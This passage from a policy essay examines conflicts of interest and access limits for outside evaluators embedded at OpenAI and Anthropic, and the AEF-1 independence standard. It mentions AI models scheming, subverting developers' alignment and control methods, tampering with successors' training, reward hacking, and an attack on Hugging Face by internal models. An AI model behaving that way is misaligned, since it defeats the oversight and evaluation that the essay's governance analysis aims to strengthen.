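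It is unclear how far that is true of the 2025 training method. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) credits the method to OpenAI and says the joint work "stress-tested" it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) says that OpenAI and Apollo developed the tests for scheming together and that "we" developed the training method, which could mean OpenAI alone or both. Apollo acted much as an auditor would if it only tried to break the method, but it helped to design the method if it also suggested changes that OpenAI adopted.

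Apollo's current task is to check four claims about OpenAI's models. Its earlier paper, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), proposed these claims as the basis for such work. "Subversion" here means a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors.

| Claim Apollo is checking | Apollo's earlier work on the subject | Risk of self-review |
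|---|---|---|
| Training did not give models an incentive for subversion | Studies of OpenAI's anti-scheming training and of reward-seeking | High if OpenAI used the 2025 method on these models |
| Strong tests do not provoke subversion | Wrote tests for scheming with OpenAI | High if OpenAI relies on those tests |
| Models did not attempt subversion in use inside OpenAI | Helped to fix an OpenAI monitor | Depends on whether the evidence comes from that monitor |
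| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Studied how awareness of oversight affects models; sells Watcher | Lower, though Apollo has a commercial interest in the subject |

The two studies in the first row would give Apollo opposing incentives. Apollo reported in 2025 that a training method reduced scheming, so it might like to see that OpenAI's models turned out well. But it also reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning can make models put their grader first, and it might like to see that confirmed. An honest researcher can hold both views, and the resulting biases may partly cancel out. Even so, Apollo would be judging the training with ideas it had already defended in public.

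Under Rule 2-01, several services disqualify an auditor only if the audit might cover their results. By that test, most of Apollo's work for OpenAI before 2025 would not disqualify it. However, helping to fix a monitor would disqualify Apollo from assessing that monitor, and any role in designing the 2025 method would disqualify it from judging training that used the method. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) draws many of its proposals from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries, but accounting's rule on self-review would be among the hardest for Apollo to adopt.

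Honesty alone does not solve the problem, because a second check adds much only if it can fail independently of the first. As an invented example, suppose Apollo's methods miss one scheming model in five. If another evaluator with unrelated methods also misses one in five, together they miss about one in 25. If Apollo instead repeats its own check, it may well miss the same one in five. Training a model on Apollo's tests would make the problem worse, as would training on Goodfire's detectors.

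### The case for combining the roles

An outsider who had never worked with OpenAI would probably assess its models badly. Apollo Research concedes in *All Science Papers* that developers know far more about their own training runs than any third party could learn. It argues that detecting scheming also takes skills that building models does not teach, and that an outside group can develop these skills by working with several labs. The joint studies gave Apollo experience of OpenAI's models and training that it could hardly have gained otherwise.

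This knowledge matters more as assessments move earlier in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because its causes arose much earlier. To judge whether training encouraged subversion, an assessor must understand what it rewarded. Labs are also more likely to show such sensitive material to people they already trust.

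Apollo's defenders can also point out that its joint papers with OpenAI reported findings unflattering to the company. The papers gave evidence that frontier models behave in ways consistent with scheming, and that more training can make models prioritize their grader over OpenAI's own leadership.

The joint papers are weaker evidence of independence than they appear. A joint paper normally comes out only if both sides agree, so readers cannot know whether there were other findings that OpenAI was unwilling to publish. The papers also presented scheming as a problem for the whole field, with OpenAI helping to solve it. OpenAI might be much less receptive to an assessment that found its current training unsafe, because that could delay a model worth billions of dollars.

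More recently, Apollo has complained about the pilot itself. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo's relationship with OpenAI evidently did not stop it from criticizing the lab in public. But more access is in Apollo's interest, so asking for it is little evidence of how Apollo would report a bad result.

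### Which safeguards would help

Apollo's arrangement raises several concerns, and no single safeguard addresses them all. Apollo researchers who wrote papers with OpenAI may be slow to see their own mistakes. The organization may want more joint projects and fees. Its methods may have blind spots that its staff share. Outsiders may also find the relationship too friendly. Apollo's website carries praise from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and from Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, who writes, "I'm glad OpenAI is working with them." An accounting firm that advertised itself with a client's praise would face questions about its next audit of that client.

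Separate teams would address researchers' reluctance to find fault with their own work. Nobody who co-wrote a study of OpenAI's training would assess that training, and nobody who built or sold Watcher would judge a lab's monitors. Apollo has promised a separate product arm, but its team page lists Marius Hobbhahn under "Monitoring & Product", so the separation does not extend to its chief executive. A small organization would also struggle to staff an assessment without its leading experts on OpenAI. Two teams that learned the same methods from each other would still miss the same problems.

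Disclosure mostly helps outsiders decide how much to trust a report. Apollo discloses the joint studies but presents them as credentials, describing the pilot as building on them. Outsiders would benefit more from knowing which of the six assessors worked on those studies, what OpenAI has paid Apollo in recent years, and whether OpenAI applied the 2025 method to the assessed models or trained them on Apollo's tests. That last detail could change how readers interpret the results.

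A gap between roles would weaken Apollo's incentive to please OpenAI, but it would do less harm after an assessment than before one. Barring evaluators who have recently worked with a lab would exclude Apollo just when its knowledge is freshest. The 48-month period that *PNAS* uses, which Bak-Coleman holds up as a standard, would cover Apollo's entire existence. If Apollo instead agreed to take no new joint projects or paid work from OpenAI for a year after its final report, OpenAI could not promptly reward a gentle report with more work. Apollo would lose some research and OpenAI would lose a good partner, but the assessment could still draw on everything Apollo had learned from working with OpenAI.

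None of this removes the shared blind spots; only another organization can do that. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, takes no fees from labs and has no monitor to sell. OpenAI could ask METR to repeat Apollo's analysis of the training with METR's own methods. A favourable report from Apollo would need this check most, because OpenAI will look for errors in an unfavourable report but has little reason to look for them in a favourable one.

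## OpenAI's embedded assessments: what the lab controls through access

Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce have different sources of funding, but their assessments inside OpenAI all depend on access that OpenAI controls. OpenAI decides which models and records they see, whom they may speak to and how long they stay. It announced its agreements with them in November 2026, two months after its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics think the agreements fall well short of that promise, and Apollo says OpenAI has since interpreted Apollo's assignment even more narrowly.

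### From the Hugging Face attack to the September pledges

OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of whether the model could work alone for long periods, scheme, undermine oversight, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. The testers chose their own methods. But across the industry, according to Apollo Research, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release.

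Apollo argues that such tests come too late and cover too little. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model, and testing the model alone reveals little about these procedures. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is an example of the timing problem, because OpenAI had not yet released the models that carried it out.

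In September, leaders of frontier labs called for pacing the development of the most capable models, starting with embedded evaluators. According to Apollo Research, the labs committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic pledged first and Altman followed on September 12.

"Employee-like" is a vague standard. Few employees of a large company can open every file, but most can read internal discussions, ask colleagues questions without needing permission, and come across things they were not looking for. An outsider with an approved list of documents can answer the questions those documents were chosen to address, but will probably miss others.

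Apollo welcomed the pledges but warned on September 30 that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on development decisions. A lab could give evaluators the access it promised and still ignore what they found.

### Three dismissals

By October 9, OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees involved in the Hugging Face investigation. The three published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The three also said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators, according to NPR.

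This dispute does not establish that OpenAI dismissed them for supporting outside scrutiny. But one of them was Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. Such a contact knows which records exist and who can explain them, so losing one makes an outsider's job harder whatever the reason for the dismissal. Employees who remain may also, understandably, become more careful about what they tell assessors, even if OpenAI had good grounds for its decision.

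### The terms of the four agreements

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says it offers the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. They include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with researchers. Of the assessors, Transluce has described its terms in the most detail.

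| Term | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Unclear | Unclear; a first phase, with a second assessment planned | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |
| Staff | Six people | Interpretability researchers | Unclear | A team working on site |
| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, and some researchers | Model internals, through Goodfire's platform | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
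| Payment | Undisclosed; Apollo generally charges a market price | Undisclosed | METR refuses money from labs | None, but OpenAI covers compute and equipment |
| Who approves staff | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may redact confidential information | OpenAI may redact confidential information | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
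| Talking to employees | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Appeals | OpenAI's dispute process | OpenAI's dispute process | OpenAI's dispute process | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |
| Publication | Two reports, including the questions Apollo could not assess | Lessons and findings as the work progresses | Findings, after redactions | A report on released models only; the board committee gets the full version |

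The assignments differ, as do the terms. Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers debug training. Apollo and METR look for misbehaviour by the models. Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored during training. If those tests are poor, a dangerous model could score very well on them, so reviewing them may be more useful than running a few more.

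OpenAI has a say in which tests Transluce sees. Transluce may review "select" evaluations, and OpenAI likewise offered Apollo "selected" models and checkpoints. A financial auditor normally chooses which invoices to examine, because a client who chose them could leave out the suspicious ones. Transluce will receive a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, which should help if OpenAI does not choose them based on their results.

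METR's arrangement is better in this respect. It will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, so OpenAI cannot substitute a smaller, tidier one. METR will decide what to investigate within that run and the agreed access, and may look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitors, following an earlier one.

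Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. This should make unreasonable refusals embarrassing for OpenAI. The record will be less informative if Transluce avoids asking for things it expects OpenAI to refuse, which it might well do because it is there at OpenAI's invitation. To prevent this, Transluce could draw up a list before the pilot begins of everything it would want to see, and publish that too.

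### Conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods

OpenAI's protocols for the assessments include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. How much these rules protect the public depends on whom they cover and who is told about the conflicts. If an assessor tells only OpenAI that a colleague is discussing a job there, readers of the report cannot take that into account.

OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for conflicts of interest as well as for security and confidentiality. Because these people will see unreleased models, OpenAI would want to exclude someone about to join Anthropic, for example. It has much less reason to exclude someone who hopes to work at OpenAI, even though that person's conflict matters more to the public.

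A cooling-off period can likewise protect the lab's secrets, by stopping an assessor from moving to a rival, or the assessment, by stopping the assessor from taking a job at the lab it has just assessed. The SEC enforces Rule 2-01, which mainly protects the audit. OpenAI is a poor choice to enforce such a rule when an assessor's ties favour OpenAI, so the assessor's own organization has to enforce it or let a third party do so.

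### Redactions and statements from employees

The published terms don't let OpenAI block a report just because it is critical, but OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and may say if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

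A rule against redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable is hard to enforce. Nearly everything an embedded assessor sees is confidential, so OpenAI will often have a legitimate reason to remove evidence it would also prefer to hide. For example, Apollo might conclude that one stage of training rewarded models for hiding mistakes, and support this with examples from the training data. OpenAI could fairly say that the examples reveal how it trains its models, and redact them. Readers would then see the conclusion without the evidence, and couldn't check it if OpenAI disputed it.

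Apollo faces a further restriction on what it learns by talking to people. According to its statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, it may publish such information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had stopped working for a week, for example, Apollo could:

1. ask OpenAI for an attestation, and publish the fact if OpenAI provides one;
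2. look for the missing week in the monitoring records, if its access covers them; or
3. report that OpenAI declined to attest to something, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

This rule is sensible because engineers can misremember things or know only part of the story, and an official statement gives the public someone to hold responsible if it turns out to be false. But the main reason to interview employees is often to learn facts that aren't in the files, and OpenAI has the most control over those facts. The rule is stricter when access to records is narrow, because Apollo then has fewer ways to confirm what it heard.

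Apollo's right to report that OpenAI refused a statement limits the harm, but how much depends on the detail Apollo can give. Readers who learn only that OpenAI declined one statement about training cannot tell whether it was protecting a trade secret or hiding a serious failure. They could better judge how much the omission matters if Apollo could give the statement's subject and OpenAI's reason for declining it.

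### Internal-only models and the board committee

OpenAI does not allow Transluce to publish results about internal-only models, even though Transluce has access to at least one. The reason may be commercial, because a description of an unreleased model could help competitors predict what OpenAI will release. But the models that attacked Hugging Face were internal, so the restriction covers the kind of model that led to the September pledges.

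It could also keep the worst results out of public view. Suppose Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed serious deception by an unreleased model, and OpenAI responsibly decided not to release it. Because the model would remain internal-only, Transluce could not publish the finding, even though the public would learn about milder problems in released models. Delaying publication by, say, six months would protect most commercial secrets without hiding such a case permanently.

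Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can then compare them with the public version and ask why something is missing. Transluce can also take disagreements about access and redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee, and can approach the committee directly if that isn't enough.

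In Transluce's pilot, OpenAI decides on requests for access, and the OpenAI Foundation's committee hears complaints. This resembles the role of an audit committee in a public company, although an audit committee also appoints the auditor and sets its fee. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but its funding policy counts the OpenAI Foundation as an AI developer, so by that definition Transluce's last appeal is to the organization it is assessing. A committee member may still be tougher than an executive trying to release a model on time, but outsiders will not see the version the committee bases its decisions on.

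### How access works as a tie

An embedded assessor needs the lab's cooperation every week, whereas a financial auditor risks losing a client mainly when it reports and when its contract comes up for renewal. Someone at the lab has to open a database, explain an unfamiliar record, approve an interview or answer a request for another checkpoint. OpenAI could affect the outcome of an assessment by responding slowly, even if it never refused a request.

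Transluce's pilot lasts only about 30 working days, including the year-end holidays. If Transluce asked for more data after five days and OpenAI took ten days to decide, half the pilot would be over before Transluce could begin analysing that data. Even if the delay had a good reason, such as a security review, an assessor in a hurry would learn to stay on good terms with the people who handle such requests, who would probably answer a friendly assessor sooner.

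OpenAI also decides what access assessors get next. Transluce's six-week pilot will end in about mid-January. Both sides intend for Transluce to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader and deeper access, but they have not finalized the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its pilot report while negotiating what it can see next. METR is in a similar position with its planned assessment of OpenAI's monitors, and OpenAI's published list of what Apollo may see covers only the first of two stages.

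OpenAI pays Transluce nothing, but Transluce could still lose the chance of a second visit, which would improve its research, help it recruit and strengthen its case to donors. OpenAI could reduce this dependence by committing now to the access it will provide in 2027, regardless of the pilot's findings.

Assessors have some power too. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and that labs can host outside organizations instead. An assessor that quit and explained why would damage that argument. OpenAI would also struggle to find an equally respected replacement, because few organizations can do this work.

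An assessor's bargaining power is greatest before it signs. Once it has moved staff, postponed other projects and told its donors about the pilot, it is harder to leave. OpenAI benefits from the assessor's name as soon as it announces the agreement, months before anyone reads a report. Several assessors that insisted on the same minimum conditions would be harder to refuse than one negotiating alone. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter proposes such conditions.

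### What critics say about the programme

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo is one of the two, but it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved, even if the employee contacts Apollo first. Von Arx argues that interviews matter because employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

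This rule would most discourage employees who have something unwelcome to say. An engineer who wanted to tell Apollo about an ignored warning would have to accept that OpenAI would know about the conversation. After the October dismissals, some employees would probably stay quiet. Apollo's right to report a refused attestation does not help here, because Apollo would not know what they might have told it.

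Von Arx also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI has good reasons to hesitate, since full access would expose private conversations and customer information, but it could let assessors search the channels about the training runs they are examining. Those messages may show whether the people running a safety check thought it was any good, even if official documents record only that it passed.

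Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak may have a grievance against a former employer, but Transluce itself made the main factual point when it wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. An organization about to start work at OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the limits on its access.

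Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors and valuable questions when nobody was forcing it to act. But he notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge of September 12. He hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access, and considers it an excellent sign that OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

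OpenAI says in its defence that the programme is new and the access is already substantial. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally.

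These are reasonable arguments for starting with a pilot, since OpenAI has to protect its models and neither side yet knows how much access is practical. The lack of standards is a weaker explanation for the missing Slack access and the limits on conversations, because OpenAI could have granted Slack access and loosened the limits without them. Its reply also leaves the September promise unresolved. If "employee-like access" was a long-term goal, OpenAI could publish a target date for it.

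### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes. It went ahead after securing the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, which it calls "meta-transparency". Apollo used that right in early December, probably sooner than OpenAI expected, when its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering one part of one model's training.

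Faisal reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" it intended to give Apollo. Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed at an "attempt to influence decision making" while discussions continued. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety. Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess the claims in Apollo's assignment.

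Meinke's description is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement, which promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints". Access to one part of one model's training would also provide little evidence about the rest of Apollo's assignment, including whether models tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI may have planned to expand Apollo's access later, in which case both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing what it will provide and when.

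How much readers can learn from a favourable report depends heavily on its scope. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI's recent models went through 15 parts of training, and a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that one of them encouraged subversion. Suppose also that Apollo would detect the problem 80% of the time if it examined the right part, and would never raise a false alarm. If Apollo examined all 15 parts and found nothing, the reader's estimate should fall from 30% to about 8%. If it examined one part chosen at random and found nothing, the estimate should fall only to about 29%. It should fall even less if OpenAI chose a part it already believed to be safe.

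Apollo could be honest in both cases, but officials or journalists might read "Apollo found no evidence of subversion" without noticing how little Apollo had examined. A financial auditor can refuse to give an opinion when a client withholds important records, which causes trouble for a company that is legally required to have one. Apollo can say it was unable to assess a claim, but OpenAI would face only embarrassment.

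The dispute also gives outsiders a rare chance to see how depending on a lab for access affects assessors. An assessor publicly criticized OpenAI, and the lab's research chief objected to the criticism as an attempt at influence. If OpenAI now widens Apollo's access, other assessors will learn that they can criticize the lab without losing theirs. If it narrows the assignment or declines to renew it, they will conclude that they can't, even if OpenAI has other reasons.

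### Anthropic's counterpart programme

Anthropic has also embedded METR, with publication rights similar to those Apollo and Transluce have at OpenAI. Anthropic's programme had produced two public assessments by November 5, before OpenAI announced its agreements. Anthropic redacted parts of the assessment of its research speed, leaving readers little to check even though the evaluator had deep access. Counting the documents each lab opens to evaluators is therefore a poor way to compare the two programmes.

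Because METR is present at both labs, it could provide a better comparison by publishing what it requested from each one, how long it waited, what the lab refused and how much the lab redacted. METR has been reluctant to invite comparisons between labs, but one limited to access would show which lab was keeping its September promise without ranking the safety of their models.

Labs have also now seen that such reports can have political consequences. NPR reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed alarmed people in the field and prompted calls for new regulation. To its credit, OpenAI opened itself to similar scrutiny eleven days after METR published that assessment. It also has more reason than it had in September to care which questions the assessors ask.

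## AEF-1 and other proposed independence rules for AI evaluators

In November 2024, the research nonprofit Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch did not say so, and many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know. Epoch disclosed the funding on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2%.

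Evaluators have since written rules that would require them to disclose such ties. Critics think these rules have large gaps, and several proposals would go further by changing who pays or chooses evaluators.

### How OpenAI's role in FrontierMath stayed secret

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI has access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch withholds. Epoch was still finalizing that set when it published this explanation, after OpenAI had announced o3's score. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI's competitors therefore could not study the problems as OpenAI could.

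OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally, according to Epoch's reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. A lab can also benefit from a test without training on it, for instance by testing several versions of a model and announcing only the best score. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but a promise not to train on the problems would not have prohibited it.

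Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could name it publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. But the contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch has admitted that it should have done this more systematically. Most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, so anyone who objected to helping OpenAI had no chance to refuse.

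Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors and the public from the outset about industry funding and data access. Its *Funders* page now lists its work for labs, including two projects for OpenAI in 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data. The page gives the amounts of nearly all its large donations but not of its lab contracts, so readers cannot work out how much of Epoch's income comes from OpenAI. Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks. It doesn't name the stocks, so the disclosure doesn't show whether they include the publicly traded parent company of Google DeepMind, one of its clients. Accounting firms, by contrast, may not own any shares in the companies they audit.

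### What evaluators require of themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 on December 4, 2025, almost a year after the FrontierMath disclosure. Its full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, and it includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. An evaluator that follows AEF-1 must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and apply it to its independent evaluations, as Transluce notes in its own policy. For each evaluation, it must also meet two conditions that Bak-Coleman quotes:

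- The developer of the system "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- The evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation".

The second condition covers shareholdings, such as a stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. It also includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time.

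Apart from the ban on control, these rules mostly require disclosure, so an evaluator with many ties can comply by listing them. Requiring disclosure is still useful: to meet such a standard in November 2024, Epoch would have had to refuse the clause that gave OpenAI a say over disclosure. An evaluator that has publicly adopted AEF-1 can tell a lab that the standard doesn't allow such a clause, which is easier than arguing the point alone.

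The Forum's open letter of September 18, 2026, is stricter, though it covers only evaluators who work inside labs. Its more than 100 signatories want labs to use evaluators that no frontier lab owns or governs, that have no other significant business with the labs, and that take no payment or reward that depends on their findings. "Other" presumably means that a lab may still pay for the evaluation itself.

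The AI Evaluator Forum also asks labs to

- embed several organizations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree;
- give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including one-on-one conversations with staff;
- let them speak to the board promptly and without a filter;
- limit redactions to a few purposes and a fixed period; and
- protect them from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.

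Neither lab that has embedded evaluators fully meets these conditions. At OpenAI, Apollo cannot talk freely with employees. At Anthropic, one of the evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. The partnership looks like significant commercial business. Anthropic's independence criteria, published in October, would not clearly exclude Accenture, because they concern equity and dependence, and a firm of Accenture's size hardly depends on Anthropic. The criteria also rule out evaluators that own part of the lab but do not mention the reverse, such as Anthropic's stake in Goodfire.

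The conditions on redaction are weaker than they first appear, because the signatories would let a lab redact material to protect "critical interests in intellectual property". Anthropic could defend its November redactions to METR's assessment on that ground, so the Forum's conditions might not make such assessments any easier for readers to check.

#### Rules written by the organizations they govern

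Evaluators largely wrote these rules for themselves. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR reports that its staff contributed to AEF-1. American accounting firms had a similar arrangement before Sarbanes-Oxley, when they mostly reviewed one another. Evaluators know which contract terms labs insist on and which forms of access matter, so they were an obvious choice to write a first draft. But they also had a reason to write rules they could already meet.

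The letter's financial conditions fit that suspicion. The strictest ones cover ownership and commercial business, and they hardly affect METR and Transluce, which are nonprofits that took no fees from labs in 2025. The letter sets no specific limit on donations from lab employees or from foundations that own lab shares, and such a limit would cost both organizations far more.

However, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, signed the letter even though FAR.AI consults for labs and might have to give up that work at any lab where it wanted to embed staff. The signatories also include academics with no evaluation business to protect, such as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the next version of the rules if people without such a business wrote the sections on funding.

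### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

In November 2026, Bak-Coleman published his first article on the Forum's members and their funders. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and published a second article on December 3, arguing that AEF-1 has "glaring loopholes".

Bak-Coleman illustrates them with an invented evaluator named Andy. Andy co-founds a lab, gives his shares to his sister, and leaves to start an evaluation organization. One of the lab's investors funds the organization through a charity. While Andy is evaluating the lab, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

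Andy would still have to disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and an honest evaluator would list all of these ties because they are all relevant. The checklist's specific questions are meant for evaluators who would rather not disclose a tie, or who have persuaded themselves that it is harmless. Moore and colleagues' experiments suggest that people are poor judges of their own bias.

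#### Past employment and job offers

AEF-1's question about employment covers only people who work for the lab while evaluating it. Someone who left the lab last week or starts there next week can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman is right about the wording, and he has real examples. In the checklist for its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR answered "No" for simultaneous employment even though one evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks separately.

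METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered OpenAI, and its checklist likewise does not show that one contributor had recently left the company. Bak-Coleman's third example is closer to self-review. A researcher consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, appeared as a contributor on OpenAI's safety report for GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o.

The Forum could easily close this gap by replacing "simultaneously" with a period of several years, like the period medical and scientific journals use, and adding a question about discussions of future jobs. Neither change would exclude anyone from an evaluation.

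#### Control by a competitor

AEF-1 bans control only by the developer whose system the evaluator is examining. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator of Anthropic, and the evaluator would comply if it disclosed OpenAI's stake. This is a weakness in the rule, although disclosure helps more here than in most cases, because any reader who learned that OpenAI controlled the evaluator would distrust a harsh report on Anthropic.

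The Forum had already partly fixed this in its September letter, which rules out ownership or governance by "frontier AI companies" in general, including competitors. But the wording leaves open whether a company counts as "owned" by a lab with a small stake in it. Goodfire could argue that Anthropic's stake, probably well under 1%, does not count. A ban on any direct stake, like the one in Rule 2-01, would avoid the argument.

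#### Future access

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. This is correct, because AEF-1 sets conditions for an evaluation, and only the lab can promise the evaluator another one.

The Forum's letter cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report* as an early use of AEF-1, but the report shows that labs can make unmarked redactions even when an evaluator follows the standard. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to the conclusions about risk. Labs removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported the report's key claims, and METR did not mark where. Readers of the completed checklist alone would not have known that METR accepted these terms partly to maintain good relations with the labs.

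The letter comes closer to solving this by asking labs to protect evaluators from retaliation, but a lab that declines to renew an agreement can always give another reason, such as cost or a change of priorities. A contract that guaranteed later rounds of access would be safer.

#### Donors' stakes

Bak-Coleman's last objection is that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The parts of the standard he quotes support this, since they cover control by the developer, competitors' shares in the evaluator, and the jobs of evaluation staff. None of these covers a foundation that owns part of a lab, so the evaluator would have to decide for itself whether the general duty to disclose conflicts applies.

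A list of donors reveals little if it doesn't say where their money comes from. Epoch's *Funders* page, for example, lists every grant it has received from Coefficient Giving, which total about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The page doesn't mention the Anthropic shares behind much of that money.

Evaluators could ask any donor who supplies more than, say, 5% of their budget what it owns, and return the money if the donor refused to answer. They could reasonably say that they do not know what their small donors own.

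#### The Forum's possible defence

Neither the Forum nor its members appear to have replied publicly to the second article. They could fairly point out that AEF-1 sets only minimum conditions, and that the September letter already concedes that "far more work will be necessary". Before AEF-1, evaluators had no common checklist to fill in. Bak-Coleman could find several of his examples only because evaluators had published their answers or disclosed the ties themselves.

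That defence would be stronger if AEF-1 had drawn on what other fields already know. Bak-Coleman counts 39 references in its roughly 19 pages, nearly all about AI and about a third to the authors' own work. The conflict-of-interest policy that many medical journals share is about a page long. Years ago, those journals closed most of the gaps he found, which suggests that the Forum could fix them quickly.

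### What the law requires

An evaluator that breaks AEF-1 risks its reputation but no legal penalty, and current law adds little.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, but it does not generally require them to hire an outside evaluator. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily, calls for qualified independent external evaluators. It allows exceptions, including for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that searched for an evaluator but could not find one. The code also provides for "appropriate" access for evaluators but does not define the term in any detail.

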